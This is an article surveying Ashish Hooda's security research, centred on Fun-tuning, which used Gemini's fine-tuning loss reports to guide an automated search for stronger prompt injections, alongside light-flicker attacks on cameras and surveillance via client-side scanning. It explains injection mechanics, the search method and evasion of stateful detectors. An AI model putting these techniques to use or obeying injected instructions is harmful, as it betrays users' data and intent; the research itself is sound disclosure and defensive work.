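# Ashish Hooda's research on attacks against closed-weight language models

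## Who is Ashish Hooda, and what does his research ask?

Ashish Hooda is a computer security researcher who studies how attackers manipulate machine learning systems and how well the defences hold up. His best-known work is *Fun-tuning* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini language models, which he wrote with Andrey Labunets, Nishit Pandya, Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes. Gemini is closed-weight, meaning that Google keeps its internal parameters (the weights) secret and outsiders can use the models only through a service. *Fun-tuning* showed that a Google service for customising Gemini leaked numbers that attackers could use to make prompt injections more effective. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email, which the model obeys against its user's wishes.

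Hooda studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi from 2014 to 2018, then worked for a year as a software engineer at Microsoft India. He began a PhD in computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in August 2019. His student web page listed Somesh Jha, Kassem Fawaz and Earlence Fernandes, who is now at UC San Diego, as the professors he worked with. His January 2025 CV lists a summer at Amazon in 2022 and two research internships at Google, from July to November 2023 and from September to December 2024, both on language models for computer code. He finished the PhD in 2025. According to his own site, he has been a research scientist on the Gemini team at Google DeepMind since May of that year. He works on post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, specifically on getting Gemini to follow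 instructions. In July 2026, the alumni list of MadS&P, his former security group at Wisconsin, still showed Google DeepMind as his employer.

Hooda appears to have given no interviews and issued no policy statements, so the public evidence of his views consists of co-authored papers and the titles of his talks. The talks listed in his April 2025 CV include two to Google's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own systems, and one at Visa Research on whether detecting attacks is a viable defence. That title shows the question interested him, but his answer has to be found in the papers.

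### Light that misleads a camera

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually in a way people don't notice, to make a model get it wrong. Early ones changed the pixels of a digital image. Later ones changed physical objects. Stickers on a stop sign made a classifier output a speed limit, and coloured patterns on the frames of glasses defeated face recognition. But a passer-by could still spot the sticker. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), Athena Sayles, Hooda and colleagues asked whether an attacker could leave the object alone and change only the light that falls on it. Sayles and Hooda contributed equally to the study, which they wrote with Mohit Gupta, Rahul Chatterjee and Fernandes and presented at a computer vision conference in 2021.

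The attack depends on how most consumer cameras take a picture. They don't expose the whole image at once. They expose it row by row, and on the Samsung phone in this study each row started about ten microseconds after the one before. If a lamp flickers fast enough, different rows catch it at different brightness and the photograph comes out striped, while a person in the room sees steady light. Write $b(t)$ for the lamp's brightness at time $t$, $s$ for the moment a given row starts its exposure, and $T$ for the length of the exposure. The lamp's contribution to that row is then the average

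$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{T}\int_{s}^{s+T} b(t)\,dt$$

The attacker has to choose $b$ so that the stripes push a classifier towards a particular wrong label. Sayles and colleagues did this using the classifier's gradients, which show how small changes to the input change the output. They optimised over many simulated viewpoints and random timing offsets, because an attacker can't know when someone will press the shutter.

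They then built the lamp from two LEDs and pointed the phone at a coffee mug. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, a standard image classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of photographs taken from varying angles. This attack success rate fell to 72% at 1/750 of a second, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. This follows from the formula, because a long exposure averages over so much flicker that neighbouring rows receive nearly the same light and the stripes fade.

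Bright surroundings weaken the attack too, and the attacker can't reliably produce every label. In simulation, the mug was classified as perfume 99% of the time, but a rifle was classified as binoculars only 35% of the time. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), also notes that the attack depends on camera settings and lighting. Sayles and colleagues expected it to be useful in dim or controlled indoor light, for instance through a compromised bulb near a smart doorbell. The study is good evidence that a person can't rule out an adversarial example by looking at the scene, but much weaker evidence that the attack endangers cameras in daylight.

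### A voice assistant that opens the wrong app

Hooda's next project was a defence. Amazon's Alexa runs third-party voice apps, called skills, and opens them when a user speaks their names, which can sound alike. In *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace, Kushal Jhunjhunwalla, Fernandes and Fawaz (2022) asked how to ensure that only the skill the user meant would run.

To show that the problem was real, they submitted a skill called PhitBit to Amazon for review. It copied the privacy policy and account login addresses from the real Fitbit skill. Amazon approved it after several submissions. During one review, Amazon's staff tried to open PhitBit and got Fitbit instead. The researchers never published the skill.

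Better speech recognition can't fix this, since "Fitbit" and "Phitbit" sound the same. Someone who owns a Fitbit has probably visited the company's website or installed its Android app, so SkillFence, a browser extension, checks the user's browsing history and installed apps for such traces. It then enables the matching skill and disables the ones that sound like it. To tell the real Fitbit skill from an impostor, it searches for a link from Fitbit's website to the skill's page on Amazon. An impostor can copy a listing, but would have to break into Fitbit's site to add that link.

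With data from 116 Alexa users, SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills people needed but failed to disable 19.83% of the soundalikes. When the researchers spoke the commands to live Alexa accounts, wrong launches fell from 23 to 6 and correct ones rose from 194 to 251.

These results overstate how well SkillFence would have worked in 2022, because they reflect a setting where more companies publish the necessary link. An automated search found the link for only 474 of the 3,659 skills that handle user accounts. Of the 162 skills in the participants' data, 72 had no such link, and the researchers verified those by hand and added them before the test. One developer added the link at the team's request.

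Hooda and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Such an attacker might lure the user to a fake website so that the extension wrongly treats the visit as habitual. SkillFence counts a site only after several sessions with at least three pages visited in each. The rule is sensible, but the study justified it by reasoning about the design and did not test it against people trying to beat it.

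### Turning phones into surveillance cameras

The third project assumes a far more powerful adversary, a government. Many online services compare users' photographs with a database of known illegal images, chiefly of child sexual abuse. They can't do this on their servers when messages are end-to-end encrypted, because the encryption prevents them from reading what users send. Client-side scanning moves the comparison onto the user's phone, before encryption. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photograph, a short string of bits that hardly changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. If the hash is within a set distance of any entry in the database, the system flags the photograph and the service can decrypt it.

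Critics had long warned that a state could misuse such a system. *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, including Tadayoshi Kohno and Fernandes, 2024) measured one kind of misuse, watching a place through the photographs that visitors take there. An earlier version, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a room in an art gallery, where visitors photograph the painting and each other. If the database contains hashes that match views of that room, the visitors' phones flag the pictures, and whoever reads them can watch the room almost as if a camera were installed there.

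The attacker collects pictures of the place and computes a limited set of hashes that together are close to those of as many likely photographs as possible. A human curator would reject a picture of a gallery, so the attacker slightly alters illegal images so that each still looks illegal but hashes to one of the chosen values. These altered images are also adversarial examples, but they target a hash function instead of a classifier.

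The researchers used ordinary images in place of illegal ones. They built a database of 500,000 hashes, added 1,000 poisoned entries (0.2%), and tested the attack at six places: the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the pyramids at Giza, Stonehenge, the Lennon Wall in Czechia and two indoor rooms. Their main finding was that the attack exposed more than 30% of the photographs taken at the target.

The average was 36.2% with a hash function based on machine learning and 23.7% with PDQ, a hash function from Facebook that companies already use on servers. The two rooms raised the first average. The researchers had filmed the rooms themselves, which gave them about 45,000 reference images of each, and there the learned hash exposed 44.5% and 77.3% of the photographs. At the four tourist sites, with a few hundred Instagram pictures each, it exposed between 20% and 30%. People in the picture also lowered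 the rate, which in one test dropped from 65% to 22% once a person filled a quarter of the frame.

Even the lower rates would worry a journalist meeting a source. The service would also have trouble noticing the surveillance, because false alarms on unrelated scenes rose only from 0.41% to 0.47% with the learned hash. Making the matching strict enough to suppress the surveillance cut the detection of lightly edited illegal images from around 90% to around 10%.

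All this assumes an attacker who can both slip entries into the database and read what the system flags. Hooda and colleagues defend this as a reasonable upper limit on a state's capabilities. They take no position on whether anyone should deploy client-side scanning.

### From cameras to language models

Prompt injection raises a similar problem for systems that read text. Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read and send their email to summarise the latest message. An attacker wrote that message and included an instruction to send the user's emails to the attacker. The assistant receives the user's request and the message as one sequence of text. If the injection works, the assistant follows the attacker's instruction and sends the emails. Web pages and code comments can also carry such instructions, and Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack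 notifications* that prompt injection against Gemini also works through Android notifications.

Many early injections were the product of patient rewording by hand. An attacker with a numerical score for each attempt can do better, by letting a program try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that help. The natural score is the loss, a number saying how unlikely the model found the desired answer. A model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. For an input $x$ and a desired answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

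$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the desired answer is a single token, the loss is about 4.6 when the model gives that token a probability of 1% and about 0.7 when the probability is 50%. Developers train models by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on good answers. An attacker instead adjusts the injected text to lower the loss on an answer the attacker has chosen.

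How easily an attacker can do that depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as Sayles and colleagues did with their image classifier. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, which for a language model means the text it writes. With grey-box access, which is in between, the attacker can't see the parameters but gets some numerical signal along with the text. Vendors used to supply token probabilities, which are one such signal, but Labunets and colleagues describe how several had cut them back by early 2025. OpenAI returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and some other companies returned none, which left attackers with too little information to guide a search.

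Fine-tuning gave attackers another way to get a number. To fine-tune a model is to train it further on one's own examples, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon all offer this as a service for models whose weights they keep secret. Most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs and chooses a few settings, then the company trains the model on its own machines and lets the customer use the result. Google's fine-tuning interface also reported the loss at every step so that customers could tell whether the training was going well.

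## How could a fine-tuning service help an attacker write prompt injections?

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* (January 2025) describes a simple automated search for better prompt injections, which the company uses to attack its own models. The search starts with a plain request for the user's private data, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps them only if they make the attack more likely to succeed.

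An attacker learns little from the model's written replies in such a search. Suppose a new wording raises the chance that the model obeys from 0.1% to 0.5%. The model will almost certainly refuse both versions, so an attacker who sees only text can't tell that the second is better. The loss, however, falls from 6.9 to 5.3. Google also uses a method that needs only text, so it is possible to search without probabilities, but with much less information.

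In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used probabilities from OpenAI's service to search for prompts that made GPT-3.5 Turbo output harmful strings. They succeeded with 79.6% of the strings in their set, spending at most ten cents on each. OpenAI had stopped returning probabilities for tokens in the customer's own prompt around September 2023, so the researchers had to reconstruct them using an option that makes chosen tokens more likely. In March 2024 OpenAI changed how that option worked, which made the reconstruction much more expensive. Such restrictions also affect honest customers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes a different attack, suggested that vendors could remove the option, but noted that developers use it to control what a model writes.

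Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, later announced access to probabilities as an official feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google withdrew it again starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for its Claude models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of 710 working connections to models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many vendors' models. Only 164, or 23%, returned probabilities.

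### What the attacker can do

Labunets and colleagues instead used the loss values returned by a fine-tuning service to guide their attack, Fun-tuning. It assumes that the attacker has an ordinary developer account with the vendor and can place text where someone else's assistant will read it. The attacker develops the injection on their own account and then plants it, so the victim doesn't need to use a fine-tuned model.

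A prompt injection has to fit the text where it is hidden. In a program, it must sit inside a comment without breaking the code, and in a calendar it must be short enough for an event. In the study, 97% of the injections were under 100 tokens long.

The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer and nothing else, a stricter standard than earlier studies of prompt injection used. Gemini sometimes pointed out that a comment in the code was meant to override the program's real output. The researchers counted such replies as failed attacks because they would alert the user.

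The set-up gives the attacker an advantage, because each search worked on a complete prompt, including the application's instructions and the user's question. A real attacker would often have to guess these. Google's own tests are harder in this respect, since the attacker doesn't know the conversation in advance and needs an injection that works across many conversations.

### Training that barely changes the model

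Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly after each example, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. The attacker uploads a list of examples, each pairing a prompt that contains one candidate injection with the answer the attacker wants. At a normal learning rate, the losses would be hard to compare because the first ninety-nine examples would already have changed the model by the time the service reached the hundredth.

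Fun-tuning avoids this by setting the learning rate close to zero. The weights then hardly change, so every reported loss describes the original model, which the victim uses. The attacker pays for training (Google's was free at the time) but uses it only to measure these losses.

Some services multiply the customer's learning rate by a hidden number, so Labunets and colleagues had to check that their very small learning rates left the model almost unchanged. They submitted the same examples many times, varying the tiny learning rate, and the service reported the same losses each time. If the training had been changing the model noticeably, larger rates should have produced different losses. They ran these experiments on the Gemini API, Google's ordinary service for developers. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the last model there to support fine-tuning was retired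 in May 2025, though Vertex AI still offers fine-tuning.

### What the reported loss contains

Google's documentation didn't explain how the service calculated its loss, which could have covered only the desired answer, the prompt as well, or something else. To find out, the researchers compared the loss with the average log-probability that Vertex AI gave for the model's own answers, assuming that both services ran the same underlying model.

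They took three prompts and lengthened the answer to each step by step. The reported loss and the total derived from Vertex AI rose together, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant however long the answer became. The size of the gap differed from prompt to prompt. From this they proposed that

$$\text{reported loss} = K(X) + l \cdot a(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the desired answer, $l$ is the answer's length in tokens and $a$ is the average negative log-probability of those tokens. Multiplying $l$ by $a$ gives the true loss $L$, which the attacker wants. $K(X)$ is an additional amount that depends only on the input. The researchers couldn't determine its source, but they suggest that the service may also have counted the loss on the prompt's tokens.

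In one example, the researchers asked the model to repeat a three-word phrase, then submitted its correct reply as the desired answer. The service reported a loss of 16.1. The true loss on such an easy answer should be close to zero, so $K(X)$ probably accounts for nearly all of the 16.1.

This matters because each candidate is a different input with its own $K(X)$, which the attacker can't subtract. If $K(X)$ were the same for every candidate, it would add a constant to every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

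The researchers ran two tests of how much this matters. In one, they asked the model ten open-ended questions, cut its answers to a fixed length and measured how closely the reported losses followed the average log-probabilities. The correlation neared 1 as the answers got longer, as the formula implies, because $K(X)$ stays the same size while the other term grows with the answer. This is reassuring for an attacker who wants a long, specific output, but less informative about the search itself, where the attacker compares slightly different prompts with the same, often short, target.

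The other test comes closer to that situation. It used three trivia questions with short answers, such as the breed of the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo. The researchers made ten variants of a question by adding a random token to the end of each, and checked that the model's answer stayed the same. They then picked the variant with the lowest reported loss and looked up its rank by log-probability. They did this 100 times for each question. The picks clustered near the top for all three questions, though they were not always the best variant. A useless signal would have spread them evenly over the ten ranks. The test was small and used harmless questions, and a real search has to rank up to 1,000 candidates at once, but the results show that the reported loss is still informative when the answer is short.

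An example with invented numbers shows how the signal can mislead a search and still be useful to it.

| Candidate | True loss | Input term $K(X)$ | Reported loss | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 2% |
| B | 3.0 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5% |
| C | 6.0 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 0.25% |

The attacker sees only the reported losses and chooses A, although B makes the target answer about two and a half times as likely. B's true loss is 0.9 lower, but its input term is 1.2 higher, so its reported loss is higher. If B's true loss had been 2.0, its reported loss would have been 13.2 and the attacker would have chosen it. C's true loss is so much higher that the input term can't make up for the difference. The attacker therefore misses some small improvements but tends to notice large ones, and has many chances to find them.

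All of this evidence is about Google's service. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed this as their one notable concern, because nobody yet knew which other services were vulnerable.

### Matching each loss to its candidate

The service also shuffled the examples before training and reported the losses in the shuffled order. An attacker who uploaded 1,000 candidates got back 1,000 losses without knowing which candidate each belonged to. Submitting every candidate as a separate job would have solved this, but each job took between a few seconds and several minutes to start.

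Labunets and colleagues detected the shuffle by uploading one example once, another twice and a third three times. The service returned one value once, another twice and a third three times, but in a different order from the upload. They also found that the order was the same for every job with the same number of examples, so an attacker who worked it out once could reuse it.

To find where the service moved each example, the researchers paired copies of one prompt with increasingly garbled versions of the correct answer. A more garbled answer should have a higher loss, so they could match each returned loss to its example by sorting the losses from low to high. In the three-word example above, the loss rose from 16.1 for the intact phrase to 41.7, 57.5 and 75.7 with one, two and three words corrupted.

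The method is approximate, because garbling an answer further doesn't always raise its loss. The researchers checked it against a slower method that recovers the order exactly if no two examples have the same loss. The quick method misplaced about 4% of positions in lists of 100 examples and 7–8% in lists of 1,000. Even in the long lists, it kept about 90% of pairs in the right relative order. When a loss is misplaced, one candidate gets another's score. The researchers considered this tolerable because the ranking was already noisy.

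### The search itself

The search keeps a human-written instruction fixed. It puts 20 adjustable tokens before the instruction and 20 after, and looks for tokens that make the model more likely to follow it. The result is a readable instruction between two strings of apparent nonsense.

Each round takes two fine-tuning jobs. The first tries a few random tokens at each of the 40 positions to find the position where they give the lowest average loss. The second tries many more tokens at that position, and the search keeps the one with the lowest loss. The current text is also a candidate, so it stays the same if no replacement has a lower loss. This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best step available at each point without planning ahead.

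The idea of choosing a position before trying many tokens there comes from Hayase and colleagues, who found that it roughly halved the number of queries. They judged each position by a single replacement, whereas Fun-tuning averages over several replacements, which should also reduce the noise from $K(X)$ and the misplaced losses.

After each round, the program sends the new text to the ordinary model and checks whether it obeys. The attacker keeps the version that succeeded most often in these checks, even if another had a lower loss. Errors in the loss can waste rounds or lead the search away from a better wording, but they can't make a failing injection pass the checks.

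### How this differs from retraining a model to misbehave

Most research on the dangers of fine-tuning services concerns customers who use them to corrupt a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which training examples teach a model to comply with harmful requests or to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Labunets and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT models with fewer than 100 malicious examples.

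Those attacks produce an altered copy of the model, and the danger comes from how people use it. In Fun-tuning, the fine-tuning service instead serves as what Li and colleagues call an oracle, a source the attacker can query repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need the altered copy, because the resulting injection works on the unaltered model that everyone else uses.

A vendor can test a fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer, which may well expose one that has learned to misbehave. The test would not detect Fun-tuning, because the model behaves just as it did before. Screening the uploaded examples looks more promising, since the attacker's readable instruction appears in every one of them. Labunets and colleagues object that attackers can disguise training data by encoding it, as others have done when retraining models. That objection seems weaker for Fun-tuning, which doesn't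 teach the model to read a code as real training can. The loss also helps the attacker only if it is measured on the exact text that the victim's assistant will read.

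## How well did Fun-Tuning work, and what did Google change?

Gemini 1.0 Pro followed hidden instructions in 82.0% of attempts with Fun-Tuning and 42.5% without it. For the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rates were 65.3% and 27.5%. A little over half of the improvement came from the leaked loss, and the rest came from steps an attacker can take without a fine-tuning service.

### The test

The instructions came from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests that Meta maintains. Each example contains a document, a user's question about it, and a hand-written instruction hidden in the document and meant to change the answer. In one, the user asks for the conclusions of a study which found that exercise improves mental health, and the hidden instruction tells the model to answer that exercise has no effect. Labunets and colleagues excluded examples that disguise the instruction in an unusual encoding,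 because Gemini didn't follow those instructions, and then drew 40 of the remaining examples at random. All the success rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be on the full set.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies by answering a question written for each example. The researchers rewrote PurpleLlama's questions because they were too crude to enforce the rule that an attack must not alert the user. One tested only whether the reply contained "10". The rewritten questions make the results more believable, though the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o's verdicts matched a person's.

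The search for each example ran for 45 rounds, with two fine-tuning jobs per round, and restarted after every 15 rounds. The 90 jobs took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free, so the researchers paid only to check whether the injections worked, which cost less than $10 in total. Running the 40 searches on 1.5 Flash one after another would have taken 100 days, but an attacker could run them in parallel from several accounts and might need only one injection.

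### How much the leaked loss contributed

Trying random tokens and keeping the best result might improve an injection even without guidance from the reported losses. To measure this effect, the researchers ran an ablation in which they replaced the losses with random numbers and kept everything else the same.

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection (baseline) | 42.5% | 27.5% |
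| Search guided by random numbers (ablation) | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by the reported loss (Fun-tuning) | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Fun-tuning's lead over the ablation | 20.7 points | 21.5 points |

The loss added about 21 percentage points on each model, or about eight of the 40 examples. The rest of the procedure added another 16 to 19 points. Random substitution probably explains most of that second gain, but in 15 examples where the hidden instruction was ambiguous, both searches also started with "Follow this new instruction:" in front of it, and the baseline did not.

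The scoring also favoured both searches over the baseline. The researchers tested each round's injection 20 times and reported the success rate of the best round for each example. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 45 versions of an injection really worked half the time, the luckiest would probably succeed in about 15 of its 20 attempts and appear to work 75% of the time. The baseline had only one version, so it couldn't benefit from this. The ablation benefited just as Fun-Tuning did, so the 21-point gap between them is a better measure of how much the leak helped than the nearly 40-point gap between Fun-Tuning and the baseline.

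Even the 21-point difference is less certain than it looks. The paper gives standard deviations of about four points, but these measure variation from scoring the same injections repeatedly, not from rerunning the search. The researchers also tried the random injections made on 1.5 Flash against 1.0 Pro, and 71.5% succeeded, ten points more than the random injections made on 1.0 Pro itself. Part of this gap may come from scoring them five times instead of 20.

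How the searches progressed is further evidence that the loss was useful. On 1.5 Flash, Fun-tuning's success rate climbed steeply after each restart, while the ablation's climbed less. On 1.0 Pro, Fun-tuning's success rate improved most in the first ten rounds, while the ablation's stayed mostly flat.

The ablation is itself an attack. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can add random tokens, test the results and keep a version that works. This took 15 minutes per example and cost as little as Fun-Tuning. A vendor that completely closed the leak would still have to defend against this attack.

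### Which instructions worked

Fun-Tuning was least effective for phishing. Hidden instructions to send the user to a fake password-reset website succeeded in about 20% of examples on 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Instructions to misreport what a piece of code does worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro but only 40% on 1.5 Flash, perhaps because the newer model was better at reading code. The success rate for every other category exceeded 60% on both models.

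In all of these tests, the model only produced a written answer. It had no email account or other tools to misuse, so the results don't measure how often Fun-Tuning would have stolen someone's data.

According to Labunets and colleagues, Google reported that automated searches against Gemini 1.5, with internal access and 15 million queries, extracted sensitive information at most 9% of the time. This is compatible with Fun-Tuning's higher success rate because Fun-Tuning generated a new injection for each example, which Google's searches could not do.

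### Whether the injections work on other models

As Labunets and colleagues report, the injections they made on one Gemini model often work on another, but the random injections transfer almost as well.

| Made on | Tried on | Baseline | Ablation | Fun-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
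| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the study, using the loss added only about four points. At the setting that makes replies least random, the injections made on 1.0 Pro scored 90.0% with or without the loss. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that 2.0 Flash is better at following instructions, including injected ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original injections did little better on 2.0 Flash than on 1.0 Pro, and the added tokens, random or not, accounted for most of the improvement.

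The loss helped much more when attacks were transferred between closely related models. On another version of 1.0 Pro, injections made with the loss succeeded 87.5% of the time, and random ones 64.5%. Most of the leak's benefit to an attacker therefore seems specific to the model that leaks. If so, a vendor could remove much of the danger by not offering fine-tuning on the models its own assistants use.

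### Disclosure and press coverage

The researchers told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. News outlets reported it in late March 2025, shortly before Google changed the service. According to Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025), Google didn't respond directly to the technique but said defending against this class of attack was an ongoing priority.

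Some of the coverage misread the numbers. BGR's *Hackers Are Now Using AI To Break AI* compared success rates of up to 82% with "under 30 percent" for traditional attacks, but those figures come from different models. The 82% is for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where the original injections worked 42.5% of the time. The figure under 30% is the baseline for 1.5 Flash, where Fun-Tuning reached 65.3%. Android Authority wrote that the attack more than doubled the success rate on both models, but the rate on 1.0 Pro rose by a factor of only 1.9. United Nations University's *Hacking Gemini* was more accurate, stating that traditional injections typically succeed less than half the time. Neither BGR nor Android Authority mentioned the ablation, so their readers would have credited the leak with the whole improvement.

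### What Google changed

In early April 2025, Google tightened two limits on fine-tuning through the Gemini API. It raised the minimum learning rate from about $10^{-45}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the minimum batch size, the number of examples processed before each weight update, from one to four.

The higher learning rate changes the model during the job, which Fun-tuning had to avoid. With the larger batch, the service reports one loss for four examples together, so the attacker can't tell which candidate did well. An attacker might get around this by filling a batch with four copies of one candidate, but the model would have changed by the next batch, so the job would yield one clean measurement instead of 1,000. This suggests that the limits made Fun-tuning impractical on that service, although the paper doesn't report testing the attack under those limits.

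Labunets and colleagues are sceptical of limits like these, because honest customers also want control over training. The best learning rate depends on the size of the dataset, and a low rate often makes training more stable. The researchers add that fine-tuning is expensive to provide, so making it less useful could leave it unprofitable to offer. Yet Google adopted both limits within five months of hearing about the attack.

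Their objection is weak for the learning rates that the attack needs. Below about $10^{-13}$, the model learned practically nothing, so customers who want a customised model have no use for such rates, and Google could have banned them with almost no downside. The limit it chose is far higher and may well have excluded rates that some customers had reason to use. That limit applied for only a month or two before the Gemini API lost its last tunable model, too short a time to show how much customers minded.

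OpenAI made a similar change around January 2025, when it began rejecting learning-rate multipliers below $10^{-5}$. Labunets and colleagues were trying their attack on GPT-4 models with much smaller multipliers at the time. They had not reported anything to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change. Customers could still set the batch size to one and control the shuffling.

The researchers' more general argument is harder to answer. A number that helps a customer judge how training is going can also help an attacker judge how well an injection works, and restricting one source of such numbers leaves others open. Vendors had already restricted token probabilities when Labunets and colleagues found that the fine-tuning loss could serve as a substitute. In October 2025, other researchers showed that an attacker can get a usable signal from a model's text replies alone. Vendors can withhold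 probabilities and restrict training settings, but they cannot withhold text replies without making the model useless.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The report's threat model, which sets out what attackers can do, cites Fun-Tuning as evidence that they can approximate a model's loss indirectly.

### Fine-tuning services since the attack

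In November 2025, Google still planned to bring fine-tuning back to the Gemini API. Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, still offers fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available there on 20 November 2026.

It is unclear whether Fun-Tuning would work on that platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that customers can scale the learning rate up or down, but it doesn't give a minimum. It lists training loss among the metrics reported for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Labunets and colleagues examined the platform, it accepted learning rates down to $10^{-45}$ but set the batch size automatically. An authorisation error prevented them from checking again in April 2025. If the platform puts several examples in each batch, an attacker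 would have the same trouble separating the examples' losses as on the restricted Gemini API.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, which explains that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster. Neither the email nor Google's notice about the Gemini API mentions security, and there is no evidence that Fun-Tuning influenced either decision.

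Some customers can still fine-tune closed-weight models elsewhere. Sawers notes that Amazon offers fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to a post on its blog (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

### How well newer Gemini models resist injections

Google has also tried to make the models themselves more resistant to prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how researchers used automated attacks to write effective injections, then trained Gemini to ignore them and follow the user's original request. They called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, but warned that no model is completely immune. In a later account of the defences for its Workspace office software, Google wrote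 that indirect prompt injection is not a problem it can solve once and then move on from.

Outside tests give reason for the same caution. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that attackers fooled most often. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 could still be accurate, since Google compared the models with earlier Geminis and the competition compared them with other companies' models. Resistance in the competition depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a more capable Gemini won't necessarily be safer.

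*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against AI agents, found that attacks compromised Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 20.2% of runs, close to the average of 19.6% across the models tested. That is far below Fun-tuning's success rates, but the tasks and attacks differed, so the comparison can't show how much Gemini has improved.

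## What did his other studies find about detecting attacks and testing models?

Hooda's papers suggest that detection can increase the resources an attack requires, but that a defence which stops every known attack may fail once attackers design around it. Eight months before his 2024 talk on whether detecting attacks is a viable defence, he asked Google's AI Red Team the narrower question of whether stateful defences work against black-box attacks.

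### Looking for suspiciously similar queries

An attacker with black-box access to an image classifier can't compute gradients but can estimate them by sending many copies of a picture, each altered slightly differently, and seeing which alterations push the classifier towards the wrong label. This often takes thousands of queries, most of them nearly alike, and ordinary customers seldom send such series. A stateful defence stores recent queries and flags a new one that resembles them too closely.

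In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting attacks from an account's sequence of queries, because attempts to recognise a single adversarial example had mostly failed. A company that hosts its own model can see the whole sequence. Their system used a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images got similar numbers. It then measured the average distance from each new query to the 50 closest earlier ones from the same account, and flagged the query if that distance fell below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. After a detection, the service would close the account.

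They tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Two existing attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377, and the attacker would lose an account with each detection. The researchers then tried to beat their own defence by rotating, brightening or otherwise disguising every query. The best disguise still triggered 97 detections. An attacker could avoid detection by sending enough unrelated queries to flush the stored history each time, but the researchers estimated that this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

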